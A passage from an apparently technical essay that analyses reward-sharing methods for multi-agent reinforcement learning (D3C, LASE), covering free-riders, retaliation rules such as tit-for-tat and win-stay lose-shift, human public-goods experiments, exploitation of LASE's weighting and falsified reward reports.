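where $A_{ii}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on its own reward in training and $A_{ji}$ is the weight it puts on its partner's. They then correlated the changes in one agent's selfishness with the changes in its partner's. The correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.34. Resampling the records showed that unrelated agents would rarely produce values this high (p = 0.018), and Gemp and colleagues describe the pattern as reciprocal.

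But two agents can change together without responding to each other. Both may react to the same fall in reward, and the correlations don't show which agent changed first. The measure may also create some of the correlation, because in D3C the partner decides how much of its reward the agent receives. Suppose both agents keep 0.9 and pass on 0.1, so each has a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If agent 1 raises the share it keeps to 0.95, its ratio rises to 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. Agent 2 still keeps 0.9 but now receives only 0.05 of agent 1's reward, so its ratio rises to 0.9/0.05, or 18, and it also appears more selfish.

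If two agents that each keep about 0.9 made small, independent changes of similar size, this effect alone would give a correlation of about 0.22. The resampled pairs would not share it, so the test can't rule it out. (The printed formula is ambiguous. If it compares what an agent keeps with what it gives, the effect disappears.)

Chance may also start some of the lapses. With the published settings, a D3C agent changes the logarithms of its shares by about 0.1 in a random direction after each trial. Over 100 trials, these changes would typically shift the logarithm of the ratio of what it keeps to what it gives by about 1, enough to take an agent from keeping half of its reward to keeping 73%. The agent's returns have far less effect on any one change. If its mean return falls by 10 between trials and the latest trial lasted ten training steps, the change in the logarithms grows by only 1%.

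Gemp and colleagues point out that equal sharing is a resting point for D3C once the agents have reached the best outcome for the group. This holds only if the constant $\epsilon$ is zero, and they set it to 100 in Coins. Their agents could therefore drift away from equal sharing even if neither had done anything wrong.

### Finding out which partner caused a loss

A D3C agent judges each change in its shares only by its own mean return. When that return falls in a group with several partners, it doesn't identify which of them could have lowered it, as it would if the agent had only one partner.

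Suppose agent 1 tries giving agent 2 slightly more and agent 3 slightly less. During the trial, agent 3 happens to start free-riding, and agent 1's return falls. D3C then moves agent 1's shares the opposite way, taking reward from agent 2, which cooperated, and giving it to agent 3. Such errors tend to cancel out over many trials because agent 1 chooses its shifts at random, but agent 2 may lose part of its share in the meantime.

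LASE avoids this mistake because it evaluates each partner's action separately, so agent 3's free-riding doesn't lower agent 2's weight. But agent 2 can still lose reward, because the gift it receives is a fraction of agent 1's earnings, which fall when agent 3 free-rides.

The four-player public goods game shows how much this matters. Suppose that all four players use LASE, predict one another accurately and consider only their immediate payoffs, as in Kong and colleagues' analysis of two players. A player that contributes with probability $\theta$ then receives a weight of $(1-\theta)/3$ from each of the others when it contributes. If everyone contributes with the same probability, contributing and keeping are equally good when

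$$(1-\theta)(4.2 + 2.4\,\theta) = 1.8$$

so the players settle at a probability of about 0.69. If a committed free-rider that shares nothing replaces one of them, the condition for the other three becomes

$$(1-\theta)(2.8 + 0.8\,\theta) = 1.8$$

and they settle at about 0.43.

| Group | Chance that a LASE agent contributes | Average payoff of a LASE agent | Payoff of the free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
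| Four LASE agents | 0.69 | 1.42 | – |
| Three LASE agents and a free-rider | 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.51 |

Cooperation therefore falls well below its former level but doesn't end. The LASE agents contribute less because each now has only two partners to reward it instead of three, and those partners have less reward to share, not because the agents misjudge one another. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction, and agents that consider future rewards might behave differently.

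### Retaliation after mistakes

Game theorists have studied for decades how retaliation spreads after a mistake. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 2, each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

Two players using tit-for-tat cooperate until one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then copies that defection, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the players cooperate only half the time in the long run and average 0.5 per round.

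Generous tit-for-tat solves this by sometimes forgiving a defection. If players forgive with probability $g$, one mistake leads to an average of $(1-g)/g$ further defections, or two when $g$ is one third. But a partner that always defects then receives cooperation a third of the time, so it earns 0.67 per round and the forgiving player loses 0.33. If players forgave more than half of all defections, always defecting would earn more than cooperating.

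Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player responds to its own last payoff instead of its partner's last move. It repeats its move after a payoff of 1 or 2 and changes it after 0 or −1. If one player defects by accident, it earns 2 and defects again, while its partner earns −1 and switches to defecting. Both earn 0 in that one round of mutual defection, then go back to cooperating.

| Rule | What follows one mistaken defection | Payoff per round to a partner that always defects | Payoff per round to the player using the rule against that partner |
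|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defections until the next mistake | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third | Two more defections on average | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 1 | −0.5 |

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes, but it also cooperates every other round with a partner that never cooperates. Excluding the first round, that partner earns as much in this game by exploiting it as by cooperating. A player thus has to trade quick recovery against protection from free-riders.

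Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that win-stay, lose-shift can outperform tit-for-tat, and Gemp and colleagues present D3C as a version of it for learning agents. The lapses in Coins resemble its pattern, since both agents turn selfish and then both recover. But D3C responds to a worsening payoff rather than a bad one. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift leave mutual defection after one round, while two D3C agents with high but steady losses would have no reason to change their shares if $\epsilon$ were zero. The large $\epsilon$ that makes their shares drift may therefore also help them return to cooperation.

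LASE forgives more readily than any of the three rules because each weight depends on what the partner has just done. A partner that defects by accident loses its gift for that step but can earn another in the next. The next gift may be larger, since the LASE agent expects less cooperation from that partner after the defection. LASE agents can still retaliate through their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they could see what both players had done in the previous round.

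### Conditional cooperation in people

People also respond to free-riding by contributing less, which harms any cooperators in the same group. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied this with 44 students in Zurich. The students played the same public goods game as before, in groups of four and with 20 tokens each instead of 1 unit. They could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 for every token in it.

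The students first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table of what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The researchers used the table of one randomly chosen member of each group to set that member's contribution, so an insincere answer could cost money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish player would have entered zero throughout.

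Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found a similar mixture of types:

| Type | Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 students | Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes more when others contribute more | 50% | 55% |
| Never contributes | 30% | 23% |
| Contributes more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
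| Other | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others' contributions. In the first experiment, only four of the 22 matched the others' average exactly, and 11.9% of the entries in this group's tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that contributions would spiral downwards if such people played repeatedly.

Fischbacher and Gächter tested this by having their students also play ten rounds, with the groups of four reshuffled at random each time. After every round, the students learned their group's total contribution. They also guessed what the other members would contribute on average, and earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Contributions and expectations both fell in all six sessions, and contributions were almost always lower than expectations.

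Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that this decline can happen without free-riders. If four people each start by contributing 10 tokens and then contribute 80% of the others' average from the previous round, each gives about 1.3 tokens in the tenth round. Contributions in real groups decline more slowly because people only partly revise their expectations after each round.

A free-rider can also cause a decline among people who match others perfectly. Suppose three players each contribute the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. Each of the three sees two contributors and a zero, so their contributions fall by a third every round, from 10 to 6.7 to 4.4. When one cooperator gives less in response to the free-rider, the other cooperators lose reward too. If they could choose how much to give each partner, the three could keep giving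 10 to one another and nothing to the free-rider.

The same spiral could affect learning agents that judge the group by a single number. A D3C agent reacts to a change in its own return regardless of which agent caused it. A MATE agent that does worse than expected because of one neighbour stops sending tokens to all its neighbours. LASE agents are better placed to avoid the spiral than the students, who saw only a total, because they observe each partner's actions and can set a separate weight for each partner.

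Other parts of the human evidence may not apply to learning agents. People brought their preferences into the laboratory, whereas a selfish learner's willingness to contribute depends on the rewards it has received in training. Nothing in LASE or D3C corresponds directly to people's wish to contribute slightly less than everyone else. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite an experiment by James Andreoni (1988) in which people resumed cooperating when the game restarted, which suggests that they had not simply learned to free-ride. A trained agent would normally keep the policy it had learned, so a restart alone would not restore cooperation.

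### Partners that learn LASE's rule

LASE protects an agent from partners that never help, but it may reward partners for being unreliable. In a two-player game, suppose a partner cooperates with probability $q$ and the LASE agent predicts this correctly. The partner receives a weight of $1-q$ when it cooperates and nothing when it defects, so its average weight is

$$q(1-q)$$

This is highest at 0.25, when the partner cooperates half of the time. It is zero for a partner that always cooperates.

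Kong and colleagues do not examine how a partner could take advantage of this, but their formula and payoffs are enough to work it out. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. Suppose the LASE agent keeps cooperating, and the partner accepts its gifts but gives none. The partner gets $1 + (1-q)$ when it cooperates and 1.2 when it defects. Its average return per round is

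$$q(2-q) + 1.2(1-q) = 1.2 + 0.8q - q^2$$

which is highest when $q$ is 0.4.

| Chance that the partner cooperates | Partner's return if the LASE agent cooperates | LASE agent's return if it cooperates | LASE agent's return if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The partner that is best for the LASE agent earns the least, while a partner that cooperates 40% of the time takes almost all of the benefit of the LASE agent's cooperation. That partner also has to be unpredictable. If it alternated between cooperating and defecting, a LASE agent that could see the previous round would learn to predict each move and stop giving gifts.

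An ordinary selfish learner probably wouldn't find this strategy. It would treat the LASE agent's prediction as a fixed part of the environment and cooperate more as long as the gift was worth more than the 0.2 it could gain by defecting. It would settle at a 0.8 probability of cooperating, where it earns 1.20 and the LASE agent earns 0.60. To settle at 0.4, the partner would have to account for the fact that becoming more reliable lowers its future gifts. LIO and opponent-shaping algorithms already calculate how an agent's behaviour changes what its partners learn, so a partner using one of them could plausibly find the better strategy.

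These figures may overstate the danger. The LASE agent can stop cooperating, and the table shows that it earns more by defecting against any partner that gives it no gifts. Defecting also reduces the return of the partner at 0.4 from 1.36 to about 0.21. The LASE agent's predictions may also be wrong in a way that favours reliable partners. When Kong and colleagues paired a LASE agent with scripted partners in Cleanup, the one that always cleaned still received the largest gifts. If the LASE agent's prediction stays below 0.8 whatever the partner does, the partner does best by always cooperating.

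A more determined partner could prevent the LASE agent from defecting by cooperating 40% of the time after rounds in which the LASE agent cooperated, and never after rounds in which it defected. The LASE agent would then earn 0.04 per round by always cooperating, 0 by always defecting, and slightly less than 0 by alternating. If it valued future rewards almost as much as present ones, it would do best to keep cooperating, and its partner would earn 1.36 per round. In practice, a difference of 0.04 may be too small for a LASE agent to learn from noisy experience.

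Kong and colleagues' uniform baseline would remove the partner's advantage from being unreliable, because it keeps the weight for cooperating at one half. If the LASE agent cooperates, the partner would get 1.5 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting, so it would always cooperate, leaving the LASE agent with 0.5. Although this baseline leads to larger gifts, it could leave the LASE agent better off overall against a partner that exploits accurate predictions.

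D3C agents tell one another their shares, which creates a different weakness. Suppose a D3C agent earns 10 if its partner cooperates and 4 if it doesn't. The partner could cooperate when the agent tries giving it a larger share and defect when the agent tries a smaller one, so the agent would see its return rise when it gave more. Giving away anything less than 60% of its reward would leave the agent better off than getting no cooperation, although a much smaller share might have been enough for a partner that responded honestly. The randomness in D3C's updates would slow the partner's efforts to train the agent this way.

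### False reports of reward

A partner can also exploit reward sharing by lying about its reward, because D3C agents train on the rewards their partners broadcast. In Gemp and colleagues' experiments, every agent runs the same program and reports truthfully.

An agent with a different owner might misreport its reward. In Coins, suppose Red passes a fifth of its reward to Blue, and Blue shares nothing. When Blue takes a red coin, it gains 1 and bears a fifth of Red's loss of 2, for a net gain of 0.6. If Red instead reports a loss of 10, Blue has a net loss of 1 and will learn to leave red coins alone. Red would have to share half its reward to protect its coins if it reported truthfully.

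Red could also report imaginary gains whenever Blue did something that Red wanted. Each report would work like an LIO gift, except that Red would give up nothing. If both players did this, each would train on events that never happened. Sharing would no longer be budget-balanced, and a rise in the group's reported reward might not mean anyone was better off.

When agents share something they can spend, such as money, they have a reason to underreport what they earn. For example, an agent that has promised 30% of its reward and earns 10 hands over 1.5 instead of 3 if it reports only 5.

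Partners can catch some of these lies. Both players in Coins see the whole grid, so Blue can count the coins that Red picks up. Checking is harder when agents see only part of the map, or when rewards depend on things that partners can't observe, such as the energy a device uses. Economists have designed mechanisms that make honest reporting each participant's best strategy. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, participants report their preferences to a central coordinator, which charges each one according to its effect on the others. But the payments leave the group, so the mechanism isn't budget-balanced, and it needs the kind of central authority that D3C's designers wanted to avoid.

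LASE doesn't rely on reported rewards, but a partner could still fool a LASE agent with actions that look helpful if the agent's value network overestimated their effect. Something similar happened in LIO, where the apple-eating agent came to reward missed shots at the waste.

### How quickly shares should change

An agent that changes its shares quickly can cut off a free-rider sooner, but it may not wait long enough to see whether sharing works. The agent loses the reward it gives away immediately, while its partner needs time to learn a better response. D3C trials in Coins and Cleanup last 5 to 10 training steps. If the partner takes 50 steps to respond, the agent will finish five to ten trials first. When the agent's return rises, it credits whichever change it is testing at the time.

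In the short run, an agent can't tell a cooperator that is slow to learn from a free-rider, because both take the shared reward and neither changes its behaviour during the trial. An agent that decides too quickly may withdraw from a partner that was about to cooperate. Slower changes, such as Tilbury and Radke's adjustment every 96 episodes, give partners more time to respond but also let a free-rider keep its share for longer.

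Kong and colleagues' agents set each weight from the action they have just seen, so a partner that stops cooperating loses its gift in the same step. LASE's predictions change more slowly, because they update only as the networks train. A partner that used to defect but now always cooperates will keep receiving large gifts until the predictions adjust to its new behavior, which gives it a reason to keep cooperating for a while.

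Smoothing the weights over time would make gifts steadier and soften the effect of a single mistake, but it would also delay the penalty for free-riding. If an agent averaged its weights over the last ten steps, a partner that had earned the same weight in every step and then began defecting would still receive nine tenths of it in the first step, and a shrinking share for eight more.
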